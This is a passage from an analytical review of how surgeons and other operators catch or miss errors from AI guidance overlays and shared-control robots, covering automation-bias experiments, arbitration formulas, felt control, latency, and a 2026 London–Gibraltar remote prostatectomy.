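These estimates are rough. If all the judgments were independent, the true rate of accepting wrong overlays could plausibly be between 49% and 71%, and the sensitivity between 0.1 and 0.8. The real uncertainty is larger because the same few surgeons judged the same few frames repeatedly.

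A deployed tool should make far fewer mistakes. As an illustration, suppose it produces 1,000 overlays, of which 50 are wrong, and surgeons respond at the same rates as in the experiment:

| Overlay | Followed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong | 30 | 20 |
| 950 correct | 731 | 219 |

The surgeons' review reduces the error rate of the advice they follow from 5% to about 4%. For each mistake they catch, they reject about 11 correct overlays. In the ResQu model, even these needless rejections would add to the surgeons' share of causal responsibility. A needless rejection may take only a few seconds if the surgeon's own line is just as good. But a surgeon who keeps finding that the software was right has a reason to stop rejecting its advice, so she might later catch fewer than 20 mistakes.

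The rates could also differ in a real operation. At the console, a surgeon can pull on the gallbladder, look behind it, wait for smoke to clear or dissect a little further before she decides, which should make wrong advice easier to catch. But she is also moving two instruments, and the overlay may have been right in every operation that month. Almost a third of the overlays in the experiment were wrong, which gave the surgeons good reason to be suspicious. I expect they would be less watchful with a tool that is wrong one time in twenty, but an experiment with frames can't show which effect is larger.

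Mock overlays can also miss important features of real software errors. Real software tends to go wrong where the anatomy is difficult to read, which is where the surgeon is likely to struggle too. It can also be partly right. In studies of software that marks the bile ducts and neighbouring structures, the average overlap between the software's marking and the reference marking ranged from 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. Such an overlay may cover most of the correct structure and a strip of the wrong one, in which case "accept" or "reject" poorly describes what the surgeon does with it.

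STITCHES concludes that human review does not reliably catch wrong AI advice and that developers should test guidance tools for automation bias before clinical use. The experiment supports both conclusions, but it can't show how often surgeons would catch wrong advice in operating rooms.

### Whether experience protects

Before this experiment, the best-known result came from breast X-rays. Dratsch and colleagues published a study in 2023 in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. In the main set, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, close to the proportion in the gallbladder frames. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI support for diagnosis, covers the results by experience. The percentages are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

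| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the beginners, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. When the suggestions were correct, all three groups performed almost equally well. A hospital that monitored its radiologists only while the AI was working well therefore couldn't have told which of them would catch its errors.

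The surgeons in the gallbladder experiment rejected 39.4% of wrong overlays, a rate between those of the moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists. But the surgeons' task was easier in one respect, because they only had to reject the overlay, while the radiologists had to supply the right category.

Experience may have a different effect in surgery. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* reports a randomised study in which surgeons watched videos of keyhole bowel operations, either plain or with overlays from EUREKA software, and recorded an adverse event when they thought they saw an injury. The injuries were real. In one of the videos, recognition was 6.7 percentage points higher overall with the overlay (95% confidence interval −7.4 to 20.8), so the result doesn't rule out either a useful benefit or a small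 harm.

Recognition was higher with the overlay among surgeons without a Japanese certificate of skill in keyhole surgery, but lower among certified surgeons (70.4% with the overlay, 84.6% without). That difference was not statistically significant and came from an exploratory analysis. The researchers suggest that overlays might distract experts or interrupt their habits of looking, but call this speculative. The result is still worth following up because a hospital might reasonably give a new tool to its best surgeons first, assuming they will catch its mistakes, and in this study certified surgeons may have been worse off with it.

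The overlay did not lead viewers to record more injuries that weren't there. The researchers rightly do not treat this as proof of safety, because a surgeon who suspects an injury, looks again and finds nothing has acted correctly.

The bowel study tested whether advice helps surgeons notice an injury and, unlike the gallbladder study, didn't include deliberately wrong advice. The gallbladder figures don't cover errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the AI failed to flag. Evidence of these errors comes from scan reading, where Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. The equivalent test for Medtronic's Instrument Exit Point would be to let an instrument slip out of view without a mark and measure how long the surgeon took to notice.

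Doctors' skills may also decline once they use AI routinely. In one colonoscopy study that Sánchez includes, doctors working without AI found adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and in 22.4% afterwards. Before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence because the patients or staff may have changed, and he treats the result as only suggestive. If it holds up, experiments on surgeons new to an overlay will overstate how well they catch its mistakes after a few years of using it.

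### Mistakes that sound right

Advice can also come as written text, and a well-written paragraph may be harder to distrust than a coloured line. Leon and colleagues wrote 15 complex cardiac-surgery scenarios and had surgeons rate the answers of five large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes the part of the study that concerns deference, in which the surgeons saw experts' reference answers after rating the models' answers and could then revise their ratings.

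The surgeons withdrew approval in 7.57% of ratings and granted it in 2.59%, so they had been too generous about three times as often as too harsh. In the five areas that counted most, they withdrew approval in 10.16% of ratings. Leon and colleagues concluded that the surgeons' main failing was accepting plausible but incorrect reasoning too readily. The models' scores help explain why, since they averaged 0.920 for understanding the scenario but 0.507 for patient safety, where 1 is the best score. An answer could therefore show an excellent grasp of the case and then recommend something dangerous, and a surgeon who judged it by its opening would be reassured.

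The 7.57% is a share of all ratings, including those of good answers, so it isn't comparable with the 60.6% of wrong overlays that surgeons accepted. A surgeon who changes her rating after seeing an expert's answer may have discovered her mistake, or she may be deferring to the expert. Some of the revisions counted as evidence of too much trust in the AI could therefore reflect too much trust in the expert. The surgeons also graded the answers at leisure, with no patient waiting.

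Spoken or written commentary could bring the same problem into gallbladder surgery. The main safety check before clipping is the critical view of safety, in which the surgeon clears enough tissue to see that only two structures, the duct and the artery, lead into the gallbladder. Software that narrates the operation might confirm that view aloud. STITCHES, a study of AI narration in keyhole gallbladder removal published in the *Journal of the American College of Surgeons* in October 2026, found that targeted prompts made the narration sound more like a surgeon's but did not make its safety checks reliable.

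This test evaluated only the software, not anyone listening to it, but the result is still worrying. Surgeons treat fluency as a clue to each other's competence, which is reasonable because a trainee who describes the anatomy well usually knows it. That clue stops working if prompting improves the software's descriptions but not its judgment. Developers who want surgeons to catch mistakes should perhaps be wary of making the narration smoother until the underlying checks are better.

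### What surgeons gain from advice

AI advice can regularly mislead people and still be well worth having, so evidence that it misleads surgeons does not show that they would do better without it. Wang and colleagues asked 40 clinicians to assess 200 cases of possible damage to the anterior cruciate ligament of the knee, with and without AI. Leivaditis and colleagues report that average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with AI, and that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors.

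In 1,000 judgments, that means about 128 errors without AI and 36 with it. Automation bias would explain about 16 of the 36, or nearly half, but removing the AI would more than triple the total number of errors. With AI, the standard deviation of clinicians' accuracy also fell from 13.1 to 1.9 percentage points, presumably because the weakest clinicians improved the most. However, automation bias affected clinicians at all levels of expertise.

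Surgeons have also benefited from AI, particularly in planning. In a study by Chen and colleagues, also in the cardiothoracic review, ten chest surgeons assessed 140 cases with and without AI-built three-dimensional models of the patient's anatomy. With the models, they made 41% fewer errors in identifying anatomical variants and 35% fewer in choosing the operation, and they planned 25% faster. A surgeon planning an operation can rotate the model, compare it with the original scan and ask a colleague, so wrong advice is easier to recover from at that stage than when the clip applier is already around the duct.

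Better planning doesn't guarantee a better result for the patient. Geng and colleagues examined the records of 1,197 patients scheduled for one of two operations to remove part of a lung. For the smaller operation, surgeons carried out the procedure they had planned in 97.3% of cases with AI-built models and 80.0% with ordinary scans. Other outcomes during and after surgery were similar.

In gallbladder surgery, researchers have compared the lines and areas that surgeons marked before and after seeing AI output. The AI led surgeons to change their markings in 27% of cases, and assessors considered 70% of the changes safer. In 100 cases, that is about 19 changes judged safer and 8 not judged safer, some of them perhaps for the worse. This result is more useful than a single accuracy figure because it shows how the advice affected the surgeons' own opinions. It would be more useful still to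 know how bad the worst of those 8 changes were, since one of them could matter more than all 19 improvements.

Inexperienced surgeons probably have the most to gain from AI navigation. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, a pilot study, compared trainees with and without it. The trainees were five or six years past medical school, and the two groups had performed a median of 64 and 81 gallbladder removals. Despite this experience, those without AI identified the surface of the gallbladder with an accuracy of only 62%, which the researchers found surprisingly low. Trainees with AI identified it more precisely and chose safer places to start cutting. In the mammography study, however, beginners followed wrong suggestions most often, so inexperienced surgeons may also be the least able to supervise the tool.

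The best evidence from live procedures comes from colonoscopy, where the doctor watches a camera picture and software marks suspicious growths. In a trial with 685 patients that Sánchez describes, Repici and colleagues found that the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. These marks resemble an overlay at a surgical console, but a doctor can look again if the software marks a harmless fold, while a surgeon who follows a wrong cutting line may not have that chance.

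Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice, like the surgeons who rejected 37 correct overlays. In another trial in the same review, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. An experiment that counts only how often people follow wrong advice does not measure this problem.

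### Trials during real operations

Before May 2024, Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues carried out what they consider the first early clinical evaluation of real-time AI assistance during gallbladder removal, described in *Early-stage clinical evaluation of real-time artificial intelligence assistance for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*. They write in BJS Academy's *AI assistance in the operating room a step closer to reality* that the surgeons and staff, and a large audience watching one operation by live stream, agreed that the AI's predictions could make surgery safer and more efficient.

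That kind of agreement shows that people like a tool, but the surgeons who over-accepted wrong overlays may have liked theirs too. Mascagni and colleagues want a better understanding of how to present predictions and fit them into surgical work before anyone argues for routine use.

A registered trial, NCT07186803, goes further by including a comparison group. According to Syfrah, a website that reproduces registry entries, surgeons or fellows (qualified surgeons in further training) in one arm remove gallbladders by keyhole surgery as usual. In the other arm, they also have two AI models on a single monitor in the operating room. A research coordinator runs the models, and the surgeon can ask at any point to switch between them or turn them off. The investigators plan to collect observers' reports during the procedure, surgeons' reports immediately afterwards, and data from patients' charts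 for up to 30 days.

The registration describes the trial's design but reports no results. Surgeons can turn the models off, which makes the trial realistic. Their use of the off switch, for example in difficult cases, could show when they trust the models. The observers' reports could matter most. If observers record each wrong prediction and what the surgeon did next, rather than only whether the operation went smoothly, the trial can measure in patients what Morais and colleagues measured in frames.

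If surgeons injured the bile duct in 3 of every 1,000 operations and AI guidance halved that rate, a trial that counted only injuries would need roughly 16,000 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Smaller trials have to rely on intermediate measures, such as whether the surgeon achieved the critical view of safety or followed a wrong overlay.

Giving the advice after the operation is a safer use of the same technology. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review, cites a randomised study of practising surgeons in which AI-supported coaching improved both their performance of the procedure and how often they achieved the critical view. Coaching gives surgeons time to replay the video and question the advice. Wrong advice could still teach them something false, but not while they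 are making a cut.

### Remedies and their measured effects

Sánchez reports that wrong AI advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. According to AI-Rx, a newsletter on healthcare innovation, such physicians scored 14 percentage points below the control group's 84.9% when they received flawed advice, and put the right diagnosis first 18.3 points less often. They were free to ignore the AI. AI-Rx calls this a neurobiology problem, but a difference in scores can't establish that, since the physicians may just have lacked the information to see that a plausible diagnosis was wrong. The result also doesn't measure the effect of training, which would require comparing trained and untrained physicians who received the same flawed advice.

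The signal detection figures suggest that warnings have limited power because they mostly make people more reluctant to accept advice, without helping them tell good advice from bad. If the surgeons in the gallbladder experiment became wary enough to accept only 20% of wrong overlays, and their sensitivity stayed at 0.47, they would accept only about 35% of correct ones, and the overlay would be of little use.

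Another approach is to withhold the advice most likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues estimated that this could reduce automation bias in their knee study by 41.7%. In the 1,000 judgments above, it would prevent about 7 of the 16 errors due to automation bias and reduce the total from 36 to 29, provided that none of the withheld advice would have helped. The estimate is a projection, not an effect measured in clinicians who used the filtered system. The approach also requires predicting which advice will mislead people, which is different from predicting which advice is wrong, because a wrong overlay does no harm if every surgeon recognizes the error and ignores it.

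If the software at a surgical console withholds advice, a surgeon who is used to seeing the main bile duct in colour may take an uncoloured picture to mean that the duct isn't there. The software would have to show clearly that it has no answer. Otherwise, withholding advice to prevent errors of commission would lead to errors of omission like this one.

A milder version of the same idea leaves the overlay on the screen but shows how confident the software is, for instance by blurring the edge of the duct. None of the results above measure the effect of this on surgeons. It should help if the software reports low confidence in the cases it gets wrong. Otherwise it could do harm, because a sharp line around the wrong tube would be more convincing than an ordinary overlay. A manufacturer can check this before any surgeon sees the display by comparing the error rates of the most and least confident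 overlays on recorded operations.

Asking surgeons to mark the duct or the line they would cut before they see the overlay has a better rationale. Sánchez describes a similar habit in diagnosis, in which clinicians form their own hypotheses before consulting the AI and then check any disagreement, but he offers it as part of a conceptual framework and doesn't estimate its effect. The gallbladder studies in which surgeons changed 27% of their markings come close to a test, since the surgeons gave their own answers before seeing the advice. They show that surgeons who answer first still act on advice, and that most of the changes are improvements. To find out whether answering first also protects surgeons from wrong advice, researchers would have to show the same overlays to another group from the start and compare how many wrong ones each group accepted.

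Even then, the method would help little when the duct is hidden, because the surgeon's first answer is a guess and she would be sensible to abandon it when the overlay disagrees. In that case she needs other evidence, such as an X-ray of the bile ducts during the operation, or a reason to stop before clipping anything.

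## Experiments with operators whose commands the robot adjusts

A surgeon can reject a wrong overlay before anything moves, although surgeons in the gallbladder experiment accepted 60.6% of the wrong overlays. Under shared control, the software's error is combined with the surgeon's own command and directly affects the robot's movement, so she has to notice the error and counteract it. The experiments on how people respond to such errors mostly involve robots that pick up cups, drill into concrete or drive around obstacles, so they are better evidence about operators in general than about surgeons.

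### From the operator's hand to the robot's movement

In shared control, the software often estimates what the operator is trying to reach, computes its own command for getting there, and combines that command with the operator's.

*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon in which the operator steers a robot arm over a bin of objects with a game controller while an eye tracker records where she looks on the screen. With six possible targets, the software first gives each a probability of one in six. It then keeps raising the probability of objects that fit the direction of her joystick and her gaze, and lowering that of the others.

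The more evenly the probability is spread, the less the software knows about her goal. Genua and colleagues measure this with entropy, as in the ResQu formula, and divide it by its largest possible value. The result is the operator's weight, and the machine gets the rest. If the five less likely objects share the remaining probability equally, the weights are:

| Probability of the likeliest object | Operator's weight | Machine's weight |
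|---|---|---|
| 17% (all six equal) | 1.00 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 0.96 |

In the experiment, the software took an average of 2.6 seconds to become 90% confident of a target.

These weights depend on the software's confidence in its estimate of the operator's goal, not on whether that goal is correct. If a surgeon looked at the main bile duct and steered toward it, believing it to be the cystic duct, such a system's confidence in that target would rise, and it would help her reach the wrong duct faster.

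The simplest arbitration rule for combining the two commands is a weighted average:

u = (1 − a) × operator's command + a × machine's command

Here u is the velocity the robot receives, and a is the machine's weight, from 0 to 1. (Genua and colleagues' software instead searches for the movement that best balances the operator's target position against the likely objects, but the weights play the same part.)

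Suppose the surgeon steers left at 10 mm/s, away from the main bile duct, while the machine steers right at 10 mm/s and a is 0.7. Counting rightward movement as positive, u is 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 10, or 4 mm/s. The robot moves right, toward the duct, even though the surgeon is nominally in control. To hold it still, she would have to steer left at about 23 mm/s. If her controls only go up to 20 mm/s, she can't stop it by steering. Someone watching a video of the instrument would see it move toward the duct, but would need a log of both commands to know that she had been steering away.

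### Other ways to settle a conflict

Switching avoids the mixture by giving either the operator or the machine full control at any moment. If touching the controls is enough to take over, the robot in the example moves left at 10 mm/s as soon as the surgeon steers. It is then clear whose command moved the instrument, but the surgeon has to realise that she needs to take over.

A rule can also set the weight by how much the two commands disagree. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, calculate it from θ, the angle between them:

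a = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

When the commands are directly opposed, the machine's weight drops to 0.002 and the robot follows the surgeon in the example. At right angles, the weight is 0.5. But when the commands are 45° apart, it is 0.986, so her command has almost no effect. The rule therefore handles direct opposition well but not small corrections, which are probably common in surgery. To shift the path a little, she would have to steer much more sharply than she intended. Zhou and colleagues recognise that partial disagreement is a problem. If the machine steers left around an obstacle and the operator steers right, a blend of the two commands can send the robot straight into it.

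Virtual fixtures are software limits that bar the robot from set regions, whoever gives the command. A fixture around the main bile duct would stop the clip applier at the boundary even if the surgeon and the machine were both steering toward the duct. The fixture works without an estimate of what the surgeon wants, but it requires the duct's location. If the software misidentifies the anatomy, the fixture may protect the wrong tissue and keep the surgeon away from the duct that should be clipped.

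Some robots combine these methods. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) rank the possible commands to a two-armed robot that installs parts on building façades. An emergency stop comes first. Next come limits on workspace, speed and force, which apply to both the operator and the software. The operator can't override these limits, which is safe as long as they are right. Within them, the robot follows the operator's command whenever she squeezes a grip button, and otherwise follows the software's command or a blend of the two.

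### Shared and switched control of telepresence robots

*Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025) compared shared with switched control in two experiments, each with 20 participants. Participants wore virtual reality headsets and guided a simulated telepresence robot through a forest where someone had dumped toxic waste. The robot could drive to its destination alone, but it couldn't detect the toxic pools or the people standing along the path. Participants had to keep it away from the pools despite a one-second delay on their controls.

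Under switched control, the robot drove itself until the participant pressed a button and steered. Under shared control, the robot always drove itself, but the participant could shift its planned path left or right. In an earlier version by the same group, the robot had returned to its own plan once participants stopped steering, and they complained of "fighting against the robot". The new version made the participant's correction part of the plan, so the correction lasted longer.

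In the first experiment, a green glow on the ground marked the toxic areas. In the second, participants heard a Geiger counter instead and also had to report the animals they saw, because people who use telepresence robots usually have something to do besides driving. The averages were:

| Measure | Shared, 1st | Switched, 1st | Shared, 2nd | Switched, 2nd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0–100) | 48.5 | 50.9 | 50.6 | 50.3 |
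| Felt control (rating) | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Exposure to the pools | 55.4 | 53.3 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Time (seconds) | 283 | 287 | 324 | 335 |
| Participants who preferred it | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Kalliokoski and colleagues calculated that the data fitted "no difference" roughly three to six times as well as a real difference. Small differences remain possible. Based on the published statistics for the first experiment, shared control could plausibly have lowered workload by as much as 10 points or raised it by as much as 5. The results come only from people who could tolerate the headset, since 12 of the 52 recruits couldn't finish without taking it off.

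Participants came closer to the pools in the second experiment than in the first, and exposure was 31% higher with shared control and 49% higher with switching. A second task may have made it harder to compensate for the robot's blind spot. But the participants were also different, the warning was a sound instead of a visible glow, and the drives took longer, so the comparison is only suggestive.

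People were evenly split in their preferences. Some liked switching because they felt more directly in charge, while others found it easier to move a path than to steer with a delay.

In *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) tested shared control on a real wheeled robot. Ten participants played a search-and-rescue game in an area about five metres square, where they had to find three markers that the robot had no information about. When participants steered off the planned path, the software predicted where they were heading and planned a new path to match. One version used a prediction model trained in simulation, and another used a simple geometric rule.

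With direct control, participants steered for an average of 130 seconds per trial. They steered for 57 seconds with the simple rule and 52 with the trained model. Both also kept the robot farther from obstacles. The whole task took 132 seconds with direct control and 102 with the trained model, but the differences in completion time were not statistically significant. Participants always used direct control first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

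After using each of the shared versions, participants rated the statement "I felt in control while using this control method." Average ratings were above the midpoint for both versions and did not differ significantly. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask for this rating after direct control, so the ratings can't show whether participants felt less in control with the shared versions than with direct control.

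In one layout simulated by Zhang and colleagues, operators using shared control steered for 34 seconds instead of 64, but the whole task took about 6% longer. They attribute this partly to the time operators needed to check the robot's new path before letting it drive. There were only three runs per condition, but the explanation is plausible, and it means that a hospital can't count all the time a surgeon spends not steering as time saved. A surgeon who skips the check to go faster loses her best chance to catch a bad plan.

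### Rescuing a robot that usually fails

The robots in those experiments could mostly drive by themselves. Zhou and colleagues instead paired people with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, that could hardly do the task alone. In simulation, fourteen people used it to put cups on plates and objects into drawers. Thirteen of them also stacked cups and took a pen out of a cup with a real robot arm, which they watched through a webcam.

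Participants tried each task three times with direct control and three times with each of three arbitration rules. Under takeover, touching the controls gave them full command. Under equal blending, a was 0.5 whenever they steered. The angle rule used the formula above. In all three, the model had full control whenever they let go. The success rates were:

| Who controlled the robot | Simulation | Real arm |
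|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Operator alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Angle rule | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |

Participants steered for less than half the time under every rule. On the real arm, workload fell from 53.8 with direct control to between 36.2 and 41.2 with shared control.

In simulation, giving the operator's and the model's commands equal weight did no better than the operator alone, and average workload was slightly higher. Zhou and colleagues think this was because one task required participants to keep moving in the opposite direction to the model. With equal weights, equal and opposite commands cancel out and the robot doesn't move. The same participants did much better when the rule let their commands prevail in a direct conflict. How well a person can correct a robot therefore depends partly on the formula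 for combining commands, which the person doesn't see. Participants in this experiment weren't told which method was active.

The takeover results show how useful a supervisor can be. Assuming the model would have failed in 91.7% of attempts on the real arm, participants turned at least three quarters of those failures into successes. However, as with the mock overlays, frequent mistakes gave people good reason to stay alert, which a reliable surgical robot would not.

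Because a success rate combines several abilities, it does not show whether a participant who lost the cup missed the model's mistake, noticed it too late, or noticed it in time but steered badly. Zhou and colleagues also warn that their method can fail when the model is confidently wrong, because the rules do not use an estimate of the model's uncertainty.

### Which subtasks the person keeps

Chen and colleagues had ten novices drill holes, place brackets and fasten screws on a mock façade, making 100 attempts per task with direct control and 100 with shared control. The machine also made 100 attempts alone, following preset rules. Chen and colleagues described the division of labour under shared control by counting the subtasks assigned to the operator.

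| Task | Operator's subtasks | Success, operator alone | Success, shared | Success, machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling | 3 of 5 | 53% | 82% | 96% |
| Placing a bracket | 4 of 6 | 4% | 81% | 97% |
| Fastening a screw | 4 of 7 | 3% | 68% | 93% |

The robot did two of the five drilling subtasks (40%), aligning the drill and making the hole. The operator chose the target, brought the drill near it and withdrew it afterwards. Chen and colleagues measured workload only for drilling, where it fell from 61.7 with direct control to 32.9.

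The number of subtasks that operators perform is not very informative unless one knows which subtasks they are. In a separate test, operators again performed three of the five, but they aligned the drill themselves and the robot withdrew it. The success rate was 72%, compared with 82% in the main experiment, and the holes were 12.2° off the perpendicular instead of 2.2°. The exchange of subtasks may not explain the whole difference, because operators also had more freedom to recover from problems in the main experiment. A hospital could truthfully report that its surgeons perform 60% of the steps of an operation without disclosing whether they or the robot perform the dangerous one.

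In good conditions, the machine performed better alone than when it shared control with novices. Chen and colleagues then dimmed the lights, coloured them, covered part of the target or the view, and moved objects through the workspace. With a quarter covered, the machine alone drilled 91% of holes successfully, compared with 81% for the shared system. With three quarters covered, the machine's success rate fell to 33%, while the shared system's was 73%.

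If every hole were either clearly visible or three-quarters covered, a rough estimate from these figures is that shared control would succeed more often overall than the robot alone once about 26% of the holes were covered. This estimate treats all failures as equally bad. In surgery, where a rare failure can injure someone for life, it would make sense to keep the operator at a much lower percentage.

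### Known faults and hidden ones

Three of these groups deliberately created conditions that would lead the machine to make mistakes. Kalliokoski and colleagues gave the robot a blind spot, but told participants about it and marked the danger with light or sound. Chen and colleagues degraded the machine's view. Zhou and colleagues took their simulated tasks from a set designed to make models fail by changing the objects or instructions. Neither Genua and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues deliberately caused the machine to make mistakes.

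None of these experiments tested whether operators noticed an occasional wrong command deliberately introduced into an otherwise reliable robot. The experiments can therefore show how well people compensate for a fault they know about or can plainly see, but not how often they would catch a hidden one. The improvement when the drilling target was covered may not have come from catching errors, because the operator chose the target under shared control and the machine could not choose the wrong one. Chen and colleagues also didn't count how often operators overrode the machine.

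A better test would resemble the experiment with wrong overlays. The robot would work correctly for most of a session but steer toward the wrong tube on a few random trials. Researchers could measure how far the instrument travelled before the surgeon pushed back. As with the overlays, they would also need to count how often she resisted the robot's correct commands.

A surgeon may notice errors in movement more easily than errors in advice, because she can see the instrument go somewhere she didn't send it. But if the machine adds a slight drift to a movement that is mostly hers, she may mistake the drift for her own imprecision.

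### Feeling in control

Psychologists call the feeling of having caused an action the sense of agency. An operator who feels that she caused a movement may be less likely to suspect the machine and more likely to accept blame. Experiments on shared control usually measure something close to this feeling by asking people whether they felt in control.

In a study by Genua and colleagues, 20 participants used three systems to pick objects out of a bin in a set order. The first, described earlier, gave the machine's commands more weight as its confidence about the goal grew. The second was given the target in advance and took over only near it. The third steered toward all possible targets at once, giving more weight to closer ones.

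| System | Machine's average weight | Seconds per object | Felt control (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight grows with confidence | 0.68 | 4.4 | 5.65 |
| Takes over near a known target | 0.23 | 11.2 | 5.80 |
| Steers by distance to all targets | Not defined | 24.7 | 3.10 |

The machine's input had about three times as much weight in the first system as in the second, yet participants' ratings of felt control did not differ significantly. Those ratings fell sharply only with the third system, which could pull the arm toward objects the participants didn't want. They often called its behaviour abrupt and unintuitive. People seem to feel in control when the robot does what they intended, even if the machine does most of the work.

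The participants knew which object came next, so a pull toward another one felt wrong. A surgeon who is sure of the anatomy would probably feel a similar conflict if the robot headed for the wrong duct. But if she has misidentified the duct or isn't sure which one it is, the robot's movement may match her intention, and she would then feel in control even while injuring the patient.

Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Shared Autonomy*, found a similar pattern with a two-armed robot. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used it to put blocks in a cup, place test tubes in a rack and drop a block into a tube. One group had no assistance. For the second group, the robot took over one arm according to geometric rules. For the third, it took over when software judged from the operator's face, pulse and movements that they were frustrated, tired, stressed or sad.

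On a scale from 0 to 10, overall control averaged 5.80 without assistance, 6.50 with the geometric rules and 7.40 with the emotion-reading software. So the groups in which the machine sometimes took over an arm reported more control than the group in which it never did. The emotion-reading software matched participants' own descriptions of their feelings only 25.9% of the time. The groups were small and contained different people, and Liang and colleagues reported no significance tests for these ratings, so the ranking could be due to chance. Still, operators can clearly give high ratings of control even when the software often misidentifies their feelings.

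The participants also missed on-screen messages that assistance had begun, because they were concentrating on the camera picture. This led to minor conflicts over control. They also had a physical cue, because the handles moved in their hands when the machine took over. If people can miss a message about who is moving the robot, a surgeon can presumably miss Medtronic's Instrument Exit Point, a mark on a separate monitor.

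Some operators prefer direct control even when sharing control helps them. Zhou and colleagues also tested their system with a man with quadriplegia who had a lot of experience with robot arms. On the real arm, he was as successful with shared control as with direct control, and 15.5% faster. Yet he ranked direct control first and reported a lower workload with it (27.5, compared with 36.7 to 44.2 under the sharing rules). None of the 13 less experienced users ranked direct control first on the real arm.

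These findings differ from those of Douer and Meyer, whose student inspectors' sense of responsibility closely followed their measured share. One explanation is that the students saw the machine's answer as a separate red or green light and then made their own choice. When a robot blends its commands with the operator's, the operator sees only the combined movement and has nothing to compare it with. Feeling responsible also differs from feeling in control, and none of these shared-control experiments asked participants whom they would blame for a failure. After an injury, a surgeon's honest statement that she was in control would be weak evidence of how much of the movement came from her.

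### What a delay does to a correction

Distance makes correction harder because the operator sees every movement late. In an experiment linking Chicago and Bethesda, Maryland, surgeons worked with a latency of 378 milliseconds. An instrument moving at 20 mm/s travels about 7.6 mm in that time.

Correcting a machine's mistake takes longer than the latency alone, because the surgeon also has to react. Suppose she needs half a second to notice that the robot is heading the wrong way and move her hand. With a latency of 0.38 seconds, her correction takes effect after 0.88 seconds. In that time the instrument travels 17.6 mm at 20 mm/s, or 4.4 mm at 5 mm/s. A surgeon who controls every movement can slow down to suit the delay, but under shared control the machine may set part of the speed. Letting her cap the machine's speed as well as her own would help. Kalliokoski and colleagues gave operators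 a lever to cap the speed of their robot, which normally drove at 1 metre per second and so, with a one-second delay, covered a metre before a correction took effect.

In the other experiments, where operators made successful rescues, commands reached the real robot arm with very little delay, about 15 milliseconds in Zhou and colleagues' study and about 45 milliseconds in Chen and colleagues'. The same operators would probably have saved fewer cups with a delay of 378 milliseconds.

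Even an emergency stop takes time. Chen and colleagues measured about 120 milliseconds for theirs. At 80 mm/s, the top speed they allowed during contact, a tool could move almost 10 mm before it stopped. For a surgeon in another city, the network delay and her reaction time would add to that. A virtual fixture that runs on a computer beside the patient avoids both of these added delays, so it protects better than a distant stop button against any error fast enough to do damage within a second, provided that it has the duct's position right.

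## Case reports from remote surgery and telepresence

In two operations in 2026, a surgeon controlled the robot from another hospital while other surgeons stayed with the patient, ready to take over. A person beside the patient can stop an instrument that is moving incorrectly without any network delay. The published reports describe how people shared the work but contain very little about AI.

### London to Gibraltar

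On 4 March 2026, the urologist Prokar Dasgupta sat at a console in London and removed the prostate of a patient at St Bernard's Hospital in Gibraltar, 2,400 km away. The London Clinic (2026), where he works, reports that he used the Toumai robot, made by the Chinese company MicroPort, with a time lag of 48 milliseconds. Two urologists, James Allan and Paul Hughes, were with the patient.

Dasgupta had two screens, one showing the operating room and the other the operation itself, according to *Robot assisted prostate surgery carried out remotely between London and Gibraltar*, a report from the IET, a British engineering institution. He could therefore watch the local team as well as the instruments, but both views depended on the connection. Allan and Hughes could see the patient directly. The clinic's announcement doesn't mention whether they also had his magnified view inside the body, which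 they would have needed to judge whether he was about to make a mistake.

Fox News reports that the local surgeons could take over if the connection dropped or complications arose, and IET adds that a 5G link was available as a backup. Libnanews, a French-language news site, points out that the announcements from London and Gibraltar don't set out the emergency protocol. It is unclear how long the team would have waited for the link to recover, who would have decided to stop, or whether the local surgeons would have continued with the robot or without it.

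The length of the delay is also uncertain. Hello Rayo's *First UK remote robotic surgery hailed a 'milestone'* quotes Dasgupta as putting it at 60 milliseconds, while the other figure is 48. An instrument moving at 20 mm/s travels about 1 mm in 48 milliseconds and 1.2 mm in 60, so the difference hardly matters to the surgeon. But an investigator would need to know what each figure measures, because one may cover only the network and the other the whole path from the surgeon's hand to the picture on the screen.

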